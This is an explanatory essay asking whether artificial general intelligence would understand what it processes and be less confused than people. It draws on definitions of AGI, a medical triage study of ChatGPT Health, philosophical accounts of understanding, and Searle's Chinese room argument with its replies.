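# Would artificial general intelligence understand what it processes, and would it be less confused than people?

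## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001, when he suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). People disagree about whether any system yet qualifies. Those who discuss AGI often take for granted that it would understand the information it handles and see the facts more clearly than humans do.

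Doubts about machine understanding are older than the term "artificial general intelligence". In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a human judge could tell a machine's written replies from a person's. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that someone could produce convincing replies in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, a survey of the term for IBM, take the decades of argument since then as a sign that scientists do not agree on what "understanding" is or whether a program can have it.

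### A case from medicine

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, tested an OpenAI product that gives health advice. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient scenarios for it, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. In one scenario, about a patient with asthma, the system's explanation included early warning signs of respiratory failure, but its advice was to wait rather than seek emergency treatment, as Ramaswamy recounts in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

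Someone reading that reply can ask four questions about the system that produced it: whether its answer is right, whether it understands the patient's condition, whether it would still be right if some detail of the case changed, and whether it is wise about what to do next. These questions are separate, but a good doctor tends to have all four qualities, which is probably why people move from one question to another without noticing.

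Understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a right answer. A printed card that listed how urgently each of the 60 patients needed care would have every answer right, but nobody would say the card understands medicine. A lung specialist who receives another patient's blood results by mistake may reason well and still reach a wrong diagnosis.

Being right in a changed case is a separate matter from being right in a familiar one. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes an experiment in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of medical knowledge and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They used the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the only correct choice. Every language model they tested did worse on the altered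 versions. The result shows that a model can answer a familiar question correctly and fail on a slightly changed version, but it does not show why. The models may have lacked the medical understanding, or they may have handled an unusual answer format badly, as some students do. They were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, so the size of the drop cannot be used to predict how newer systems would do.

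epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 960 replies, the system in the triage study treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, though it correctly identified classic ones such as stroke and anaphylaxis. When a scenario was changed to play down the symptoms, the advice shifted towards less urgent care with an odds ratio of 11.7, where 1 would mean no shift. Some shift might be reasonable, since a patient who plays down a pain may have less of it, but a shift of that size suggests that the wording influenced the advice considerably, as well as the clinical facts.

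In the asthma case, the system identified the danger and then recommended waiting. This was an error like a wrong diagnosis, rather than a lack of wisdom, because the researchers had a reference answer for how urgent each case was. Wisdom, roughly good judgement about what matters and what to do when goals conflict and knowledge is limited, is needed more where no reference answer exists. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* separates diagnosis from "management reasoning", which includes choosing further tests, making a plan that takes the patient's preferences into account, and deciding whether to watch and wait. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* starts from the fact that many of these decisions have no single correct recommendation. A surgeon can identify a frail patient's tumour exactly,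 adjust the diagnosis correctly when a new scan arrives, and then press her to have an operation that she has good reason to refuse. A receptionist who mistakes asthma for a panic attack can still take the right next step by calling an ambulance because the caller cannot finish a sentence.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to check, because no one can score it directly. One indirect test is the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes how Arya Rao and colleagues gave 21 general-purpose language models 29 standard cases, revealing the information in stages. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).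 If understanding a condition includes knowing what else would produce the same signs, that pattern suggests the models can give right answers they don't fully understand. But listing the possibilities early, with little information, is also a harder task than naming the disease once all the results are in, and human doctors find it harder too.

### Information processing and language models

Information processing here means turning inputs into outputs by a procedure, whether or not anything is understood along the way. A pocket calculator does this, and so does a human brain, on the view that shaped cognitive science. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe the discipline as having set out to explain the mind as a system that represents and transforms information. Saying that a machine "merely processes information" therefore doesn't distinguish it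 from a person, and the amount it processes isn't enough to set it apart from a very large calculator.

Keller and Eisenmann also set out a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels. The computational level covers which problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure. Two systems can solve the same problem by quite different procedures. Much of the disagreement over machine understanding is between people who agree that a system solved the problem but disagree about whether its procedure matters.

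Most of the current evidence comes from language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, billions in the larger models. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, the program first cuts a text into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words; a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It then turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, which can encode some of what the token might mean. A series of layers adjusts every vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the program gives a probability for every token that could come next.

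Developers train the network by running this over enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting the adjustable numbers to improve its predictions. They don't write in rules about particular subjects such as asthma. They usually train the network further on examples of instructions and suitable replies, and then on human raters' preferences between replies. For so-called reasoning models, they add training that rewards success at problems, in which the model produces intermediate steps before its answer. Many current models also handle images and sound, which the program converts into tokens as well.

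Engineers thus know a language model's hardware, arithmetic and training target in full detail. They still cannot tell from these how a trained model gets from a list of symptoms to "asthma", because training produced that procedure and no person designed it. Researchers call this the black-box problem. It weakens arguments on both sides of the dispute, since the procedure may be complex even if the training target is simple, and may fall short of understanding even if the output is good. Language models are also distinct from AGI, because a language model may fall well short of AGI and an AGI might turn out to be some other kind of system.

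### What people put into the definition of AGI

The definition of AGI at the start of this section leaves out understanding because writers disagree about whether to include it. Google Cloud's *What is artificial general intelligence* describes a machine with the "ability to understand or learn any intellectual task" that a human can. Kyambadde's (2023) philosophy thesis, *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, calls the concept poorly defined but finds emerging agreement that it involves the ability to understand, learn and apply knowledge across many tasks. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* gives a very similar definition, with "reason" in place of "understand".

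Other definitions don't mention the mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that act with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at most work that has economic value. *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites reporting of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would be achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet or miss that condition for reasons unrelated to whether its systems understand anything.

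Researchers who want to measure progress toward AGI have mostly defined it by what a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine definitions and recommended focusing on capabilities rather than the processes behind them. They stated that an AGI therefore need not think or understand in a human-like way. Searle had used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. Morris and colleagues saw no accepted method for finding out whether a machine has such attributes, especially consciousness, so they left them out of their definition. Burnell and colleagues take the same approach in their list of ten cognitive faculties.

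*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to describing what happens inside a system, though its tests still measure performance. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities separately, each worth a tenth of the score, because a system might get through broader tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

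These differences change whether the same machine counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are already AGI against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the performance-based family supported the claim. He did the scoring alone and calls the exercise a demonstration, so it is weak evidence about those systems. He also argues, usefully, that definitions of AGI tend to look like descriptions when they are really stipulations, with hidden choices about which humans the machine is compared with, at which tasks and under what conditions.

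### Three readings of "necessarily"

The claim that AGI would necessarily understand what it processes has at least three readings, depending on what "necessarily" means. An argument for one reading may not support the others.

On the definitional reading, AGI understands because understanding is part of what "AGI" means. On the competence reading, understanding is not part of the definition, but general ability requires it, so a machine without understanding would fail at some part of the full range of human intellectual work. On the more modest practical reading, an AGI without understanding may be possible in principle, but the systems people are likely to build will understand because of how people build them. Similarly, a student could in principle pass every physics exam by memorizing the answer to every possible question, but no actual student does this because learning some physics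 is much less work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes, along nearly the same lines, three ways a definition can fit existing usage. It may capture the sense of the word. It may have no possible counterexamples, as with "water is H2O", which on a widely held view could not have been false even though "water" does not mean "H2O". Or it may merely have no actual counterexamples, as with "George Washington is the first President of the United States". The definitional reading makes understanding part of the sense of "AGI". The competence reading treats the link between AGI and understanding like the one between water and H2O. The practical reading is closest to the Washington example, though it also covers machines nobody has built yet.

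The definitional reading supports a short argument:

1. An AGI is, by definition, a machine able to understand any intellectual task that a human can.
2. This machine is an AGI.
3. Therefore this machine understands.

The argument is valid, but it does not help with any actual machine. An invented word from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why. A "raimex" is defined as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are certain to be rational, and no observation could show otherwise, but only because the word is defined that way. The definition does not tell anyone whether raimexes exist, and a person who wants to know whether a creature is a raimex has to find out first whether it is rational. In the same way, anyone who accepts the first premise has to establish that the machine understands before asserting the second, so the conclusion only repeats what was already established.

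In practice, the argument persuades because the meaning of "AGI" changes partway through. A company announces that its system is an AGI because it outperforms people at most paid work or passes a battery of cognitive tests. A listener who learned the term from a definition like Google Cloud's concludes that the system understands. Both uses of the term are legitimate, but the company has shown only that its system is an AGI in the capability sense, and the listener's conclusion requires the sense that includes understanding.

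The first premise may, as a defender might argue, report what people already mean by "intelligence". A machine without understanding would then not be intelligent in the ordinary sense, however well it performed. This would be a reason to withhold the word from some machines, but it would not settle which ones, just as knowing that bachelors are unmarried does not reveal whether a particular man has a wife. Leaving understanding out of the definition, as Morris and colleagues do, does not settle the question either. It makes it possible to call a system AGI without deciding whether it understands, and they neither show nor claim to show that such a system lacks understanding.

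That leaves the competence reading and the practical reading as substantive claims, and they depend on different evidence. A coherent description of a possible machine with the full range of human intellectual ability and no understanding would refute the competence reading, even if the machine were too expensive to build. It would not affect the practical reading, which depends on what training actually produces. The competence reading, if true, would support the practical reading, but the reverse does not hold. If general ability requires understanding, then any machine with that ability will understand, however it was built. But if language models turned out to understand a great deal, a later design might still reach the same level of performance without understanding.

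### The two assumptions

The first assumption to test is that an AGI would understand the information it processes, in either the competence or the practical sense. The second is that it would be less confused than people, or wiser. Confusion here means treating distinct things as the same, or holding inconsistent ideas, without noticing. A person who is not confused can still be ignorant. Being less confused is also different from being wiser, because someone can keep every concept straight and still have poor judgement about what to do.

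Neither assumption follows from the other. People often get confused about subjects they understand well, such as probability. A simple filing program will keep the records of two patients with the same surname separate when a tired clerk would merge them, though nobody supposes that the program understands what a patient is.

The second assumption also contains a comparison, so it needs to specify which people to compare the machine with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Morris and colleagues measure a system against adults who already have the skill in question, and Hendrycks and colleagues against one well-educated adult. A system might be less confused about statistics than a typical school-leaver but more confused than a working statistician.

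These measurements leave out some of what people mean by wisdom. Burnell and colleagues include metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor it, among their ten faculties. But they class a system's willingness to take risks, and how well its values match those of the people it serves, as "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, and they leave a full treatment of these to other work. Even if a system reached the top of all ten scales, its decisions about whether to send the asthma patient to hospital, or how hard to press treatment on someone who does not want it, could therefore still depend partly on propensities the scales do not measure.

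## What understanding is

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, largely neglected understanding until the late twentieth century. Philosophers who have since studied it disagree about a lot, but most start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. A student who has memorized many facts from a textbook may therefore know a lot but understand little. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information about a subject (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*, 2021). Wayne Riggs holds that it requires appreciating how the parts of a subject fit together and what role each plays in the whole, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. In *The Value of Understanding*, Grimm (2011)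 finds the same idea in ancient Greek philosophy, whose word *episteme* some scholars now translate as "understanding" rather than "knowledge".

The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to an ability: someone who understands a system can answer the question "What if things had been different?" An examiner can test this ability, but can't check metaphors such as "seeing" and "grasping". On this approach, understanding something means knowing how its parts depend on one another, so that one can say what would change if something were different. A mechanic who understands engines can say which changes to one part will affect the others, even in an engine she has never seen. In asthma, the airways narrow, less air gets through, and the oxygen in the blood may fall. A doctor who understands this knows that a drug that opens the airways should improve both airflow and blood oxygen, while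 giving the patient oxygen may raise the oxygen level but will leave the airways as narrow as before.

Woodward's question also helps to separate understanding from the feeling of understanding, which is unreliable. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, but get it badly wrong when they have to explain it. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

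### Knowing why on someone's word

A child whose house has burned down may learn from her parents that faulty wiring caused the fire. She now knows why the house burned down. But as Wei (2026) observes in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, she may be unable to explain how wiring starts a fire. She might also have no idea whether the house would have survived if the electricity had been off.

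The child has learned the cause of the fire, so her case is awkward for the old and simple view that people who know something happened come to understand why when they learn its cause. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces this view back at least to Aristotle. Alison Hills, a philosopher who has written mainly about moral understanding, thinks the child lacks control over the connection between the wiring and the fire. Hills lists six abilities needed to understand why something is so. A person with them can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, work out the conclusion from the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do these last two in similar cases. An electrician who hears that rats have chewed the cables next door will conclude that the neighbours' house is at risk too, but the child probably won't.

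On Hills's view, understanding is hard to pass on by telling, as skills generally are. Her critics point to cases where telling seems to work. If someone arrives late and says "traffic", the listener understands at once why they were late. Others doubt that the abilities she describes are special. Kareem Khalifa argues that scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another, so that understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, also classes understanding as a kind of knowledge, because luck can undermine both in the same way. Christoph Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but never draws an inference. It seems to understand everything, though a follower of Hills would deny that it does.

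The two sides disagree less than they seem to. "Traffic" works because the listener already knows how traffic delays people, and defenders of telling accept that the hearer needs this kind of background. Neither side has to say that the child understands more than a little. A sensible way to test how much someone understands is therefore to ask about something that the sentence they heard did not cover. Language models have learned mostly from what people wrote, so a model that gives a correct explanation could be in the position of either the child or the electrician.

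### A framework for asking about machines

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) bring together these philosophical accounts and how AI researchers test their systems. They give every question about machine understanding the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing it might understand. "Do language models understand language?" is vague about both, because T could be the meanings of words or the rules of English grammar, and S could be any of four kinds of thing.

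A base system is a general technique or design, such as language models as a class. Its human counterpart would be the species. A trained system is one product of that technique, such as GPT-4, with its adjustable numbers fixed after training. An embedded system is a trained system that has outside help while it works, such as the internet or a person who prompts it to go step by step, much as a logic graduate may work with pencil and paper. In a distributed system, the whole group, such as the model and the person prompting it, is the candidate for understanding, and no single member needs to understand the target. People already talk about human groups this way when they ask whether the scientific community understands consciousness.

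Arguments about AI often mix up these levels. If one product misjudges asthma cases, that is evidence about a trained system, but only weak evidence about language models as a class. If a system succeeds with a skilled person prompting it at every step, the success may belong to the two together. The levels can also be hard to tell apart, because some products that look like a single model pass each query to one of several models.

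Chen and colleagues then divide accounts of understanding into two families. On a model-based account, understanding is something inside a system, such as a representation of how its subject works. On an ability-based account, it is what the system can do across a range of cases. Good test results could be part of understanding itself on an ability-based account, but on a model-based account they are only evidence of what the system has inside. Examiners rely on such evidence when they license lawyers. Because of how people come to pass the bar exam, a high mark usually goes with legal knowledge and an ability to handle new cases, but a machine with the same mark may have neither.

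Some philosophers add a requirement to one or other family. One possible requirement is a suitable causal history, meaning that the system's representations or abilities must have come from the target in the right way. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". We can find out that this class has to do with strawberries by looking at the training pictures and at what the people who labelled them had in mind. History can also be the only thing that distinguishes two systems or two targets. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. Sessions with another, very similar woman would have left the program in exactly the same state, but they never took place. It seems natural to say that the therapist understands Alex and not the other woman.

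Understanding may also require subjective experience. Perhaps nobody fully understands a grieving friend without some sense of what grief feels like. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding in general needs consciousness.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

To show how much depends on which account of understanding we choose, Chen and colleagues invent two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds.

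LOOK-UP is a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and answers. It contains observed distances for one second, two seconds and so on, and it returns the distance stored beside the time it receives. EQUATION calculates its answer from a formula that follows from Newton's laws:

d = 0.5 × g × t²

Here d is the distance, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For a fall of two seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. A real object falls slightly less far because of air resistance, which the formula leaves out. LOOK-UP's observations include this effect, so it can be more accurate than EQUATION for the times on its list. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

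Two imaginary scientists accept these figures but still disagree. Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because of its internal structure.

On a model-based account, Dr Decode is right. EQUATION contains an explicit formula for how distance depends on time, which implies that doubling the time quadruples the distance. Someone could recover roughly the same relationship by comparing LOOK-UP's entries, but LOOK-UP never compares them. An internal representation would hardly count as understanding, however, if it had no influence on what the system does. We would likewise hesitate to say that a person understands Newton's law of gravitation if she constantly misapplies it, even if a scan showed that her brain encoded it. EQUATION's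 formula does influence what it does, since EQUATION uses it to work out every answer.

On an ability-based account, which system understands better depends on which abilities count. If only the score on this test counts, LOOK-UP understands better, because it scored 83 and EQUATION scored 76. But researchers normally treat a score as evidence of a more general ability, which they test with cases the system has not met. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry. If new cases count, EQUATION understands better on this account too. It is then hard to say exactly what EQUATION understands. Its success with heavy objects in a vacuum might justify crediting it with some understanding of those, but not of falling objects in general, which include leaves.

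EQUATION does better than the table on Woodward's question, but by less than one might expect from a law of physics. As described, the program takes only a time as input, so it can handle only a longer or shorter fall. To find out what would happen on the Moon, someone has to replace 9.8 with about 1.6, which gives 3.2 metres after two seconds. That replacement is possible in the formula but not in the table. Neither system can predict what would happen if the air were thinner.

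If a suitable causal history is also necessary, the answer depends on facts that the example leaves open. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection with particular objects falling through air. It may then have some understanding of those falls, though it would be generous to credit it with understanding gravity. If someone made up the entries and 83% of them happened to be right, LOOK-UP would get the same score but, on this requirement, understand nothing about falling objects. The example does not specify where EQUATION came from, but its formula makes it likely that real measurements shaped it at some point. Its abilities would support a claim that it understands something wider, such as gravity itself.

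Anyone who thinks understanding requires subjective experience will say that neither program understands, since presumably neither feels anything.

LOOK-UP therefore clearly ranks first only if understanding is just the score on a fixed test. That is a narrow version of the ability-based account, and the way researchers design their tests suggests that few of them hold it. The black-box problem makes it hard to tell whether a real language model's procedure is more like the table or the formula.

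### Whether understanding must be true to the facts

EQUATION gets credit for understanding even though its formula is strictly false of any object falling through air. Such formulas are idealizations, descriptions that scientists simplify on purpose. Elgin (2023) argues in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that science gives us understanding through models, idealizations and distortions, and that understanding a subject therefore cannot consist only of true beliefs. Linda Zagzebski makes a similar point about the usual figure for how fast objects accelerate towards the Earth in a vacuum, which ignores the pull of everything except the Earth. She thinks that for most purposes people understand more by believing this figure than by struggling with the vastly more complicated truth.

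Elgin also gives examples in which someone understands a subject despite being mistaken about something central to it. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes is slightly wrong, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. She still has some grasp of evolution, and a better one than a child who thinks that humans did not evolve. Copernicus believed that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle. Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, and later astronomers corrected Kepler, but Copernicus understood the motions of the planets better than earlier astronomers did.

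Without some requirement of truth, understanding seems too easy to achieve. A drug-induced delusion can be very coherent. If coherence were enough, two people could understand a subject equally well while each denied everything the other believed about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people take back claims to understanding when they discover their mistakes, as a student does after a bad exam result, which would be odd if truth did not matter.

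Those who hold that understanding requires truth have two main replies to the argument from idealizations. Duncan Pritchard distinguishes accepting a statement from believing it. The ideal gas law describes a gas that does not exist. A chemist who uses the law accepts it for her calculations without believing that there is such a gas, so she need not have any false beliefs. Michael Strevens argues that the false parts of an idealization are useful because they mark what makes no difference. The ideal gas law sets the long-range forces between molecules at zero, which helps people see that those forces are too weak to affect the result. On his view, the scientist understands the true part, namely which factors matter and which do not.

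These replies work well for the gas law but badly for Copernicus, who believed that orbits were circular rather than accepting this as a convenient fiction. The seven-year-old also believes her claim about apes. For cases like these, Kvanvig offers a compromise in which a person can understand a subject despite false peripheral beliefs, so long as the central ones are true. But nobody has given a satisfactory account of what makes a belief central, and the compromise still implies that a single central error leaves Copernicus with no understanding of the planets. It seems better to say that he understood a good deal, because he had many of the dependences right, and would have understood more without the mistake. This view accommodates Elgin's examples and still counts delusion as a failure, since a deluded person has the dependences wrong.

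Pritchard's reply implies that a machine's use of an idealization isn't evidence that it lacks understanding. But it matters a great deal whether anything in the machine keeps track of where the idealization fails. A chemist who took the ideal gas law for the literal truth would understand gases less well than her colleagues, who know when to stop relying on it. EQUATION has no way to track where its formula fails. If asked about a feather, it would apply the same formula and give a wildly wrong distance without indicating a problem.

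### Understanding as compression

EQUATION also has the advantage of being shorter than LOOK-UP. Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, proposes that understanding is this kind of compression. His main example comes from teaching logic. A student who has just crammed for an exam may be able to recite a 20- or 30-step proof that the teacher has never memorized. But the student is lost if he forgets one step in the middle, while the teacher remembers a few basic facts and rules and rebuilds the proof from them when he needs it.

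Wilkenfeld defines understanding by comparison. One person understands something better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter representation. "Useful" depends on the context, and she must also have some idea of which information is relevant. To measure shortness, he borrows an idea from statistics called minimum description length. To describe a body of data D, one can state a general hypothesis H and then whatever is needed to recover the data from it. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the total as small as possible:

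L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the length of the hypothesis, and the second is the length of the data given the hypothesis. A sequence of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 shrinks to a rule and a starting digit. For a thousand measured falls of a steel ball, the formula and a list of small corrections for the air would take much less space than listing the thousand distances. For a feather, the corrections might take almost as much space as the distances, so the formula would save very little. A formula therefore shortens the total description only where it captures a real regularity.

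Wilkenfeld considers several objections to his own definition. One is that his six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting overran, though she seems to have nothing to compress. He replies that she does understand, but less well than his wife, who has sat through such meetings and can work out much more from the same sentence. Another objection is that in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a contradiction would be a very short representation that generates every true statement. It would also generate every false one, so the definition needs a limit on how much false information a representation can generate.

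The most serious objection here is that much compression involves no understanding. Someone might shorten a proof, for example, by noticing that the same symbol happens to occur ten times in a row. Wilkenfeld answers that his account is about understanding in people, who would hardly ever store a proof that way, and that the compression people find useful generally brings understanding. This may be right about people, but it does little to help with machines. An ordinary file-compression program can shrink a physics textbook and restore every word without understanding any physics. We need some further reason to think a machine's compression is the right kind before we count it as understanding.

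The further condition may be that the short version must still support explanations. Wei shows how compression can destroy them. An investigator who considers lightning, arson, a campfire and a power line as possible causes of a forest fire can combine them into the statement that one of the four was responsible. This covers every possibility but no longer identifies what started the fire. *Compressing Graphs* reaches a similar conclusion differently, by treating what a person understands as a network of connections that gets compressed. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reserve the highest of their three grades of understanding for a model that has replaced memorized facts with a compact principle connecting them.

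With a condition of this kind, compression seems to be one way of seeing how things hang together rather than a rival to that idea, because a record of how things depend on one another is usually shorter than a list of everything that results. Chen and colleagues class Wilkenfeld's view as a hybrid because it requires both something inside the system and the ability to use it. Compression is a useful sign of understanding, but the file-compression program shows that it isn't enough on its own.

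### Degrees and subjects

In almost every example so far, understanding has been a matter of degree. A child asked why the Earth orbits the Sun may say that the Sun's gravity keeps it going round, and a primary-school teacher would rightly accept that. The same answer would fail in a university astrophysics seminar. Wei takes this to mean that the standard is higher in the seminar, not that the child understood nothing.

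Wei builds a formal logic around such standards, in which a person can meet the first, second or any later standard for understanding why something is so. To meet the first, she needs an explanation. To meet the second, which Wei associates with everyday understanding, she must also grasp why that explanation works. A typical scientist would meet some higher standard, and ideal understanding would mean meeting every standard in an endless series. Anyone who meets one standard also meets all the lower ones. The logic leaves open what makes one standard more demanding than another. It could be more detail, for example, or answers that hold up under a wider range of changes.

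Different accounts fill that gap differently. On some model-based accounts, Newton's laws of motion give deeper understanding than Kepler's laws of the planets, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding means performing well over a wider range. If understanding depends on history, a system that has learned about strawberries from pictures as well as text may understand them better than one that has only read about them. A system can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, argues that accuracy and ability are separate standards for judging understanding. LOOK-UP can be more accurate than EQUATION for the times in its table but less able overall, and there may be no single scale for combining the two results.

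What understanding requires probably also varies by subject. An account of understanding that works for falling objects may leave out something important about understanding a person, where shared history or experience is more likely to matter. The claim that an AGI would understand what it processes is therefore many claims, each about a particular subject and standard. A machine might meet a physicist's standard for explaining why planets stay in orbit, but only a child's standard for explaining why a widow keeps her husband's coat.

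## Arguments that a machine could process information without understanding it

LOOK-UP gave right answers about falling objects without grasping how distance depends on time. Some philosophers have described a more capable machine that would give every answer a competent person would and still understand nothing. If such a machine is possible, general ability does not require understanding, and the competence reading of the claim about AGI is false.

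### The Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Its admirers claimed that it literally understood the story and helped to explain how people understand stories.

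Searle tested this claim by imagining himself doing the program's work. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching symbols across the batches by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the rules become so good that his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and people outside find both sets of answers equally good. But he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese. Since he has everything that the program could give a computer, Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

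Searle later turned this into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists as a "Derivation from Axioms". In outline, it goes:

1. Programs are formal: they specify what to do with symbols by shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents: a thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Form is not enough for content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

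Programs are formal almost by definition, and few people would deny that thoughts are about things. The argument therefore depends on the claim that form is not enough for content, and Searle offers the room as evidence for it.

Searle's conclusion, which is narrower than people often suppose, is that the right program is not enough by itself to produce understanding. He thought that machines could think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, and he allowed that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too. His argument therefore does not rule out a computer that understands because of something other than its program, such as its physical construction or its connections with the world.

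Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He said that he understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all. But he thought a computer had no understanding, not even the partial kind he had of German. So a critic who says that the room understands a little Chinese disagrees with him just as much as one who says that it understands Chinese perfectly.

### Replies to Searle

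According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either.

Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle inferred that the system wouldn't either, since it would be only a part of him. This doesn't necessarily follow. A modern computer that can't read an old file may be able to run a program that imitates an older computer, and the imitated computer can read it. Similarly, the man might be running a system that understands Chinese even though he doesn't. He has no idea what a Chinese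 story was about when asked in English, but he writes down a good answer when asked in Chinese.

Some defenders say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two are nothing alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes what the English-speaking man knows about the Chinese symbols, and the defenders already agree that he doesn't understand them. However, their only reason to think that something else in him does is that the answers are good. Searle fairly objects that this begs the question, because he set out to show that good answers are not enough.

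At this point both sides rely on intuition. Searle found it hard to believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form a system that does. His opponents find it implausible that something could answer every question about a story without in any sense following it. An ability-based account of understanding favours the opponents. On a model-based account, the answer depends on what the rulebook contains, which Searle says little about.

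The robot reply accepts that the room lacks a connection between its symbols and the things they stand for, and proposes to add one by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules. He added that the reply gives up the position he was attacking, because it says that understanding requires causal relations with the world as well as a program. He was right about this, but people who care whether machines, rather than programs, can understand lose little by conceding it. His first answer has the same weakness as before. The man inside the robot doesn't see what is in front of the camera, but no neuron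 in a person's visual system sees anything either.

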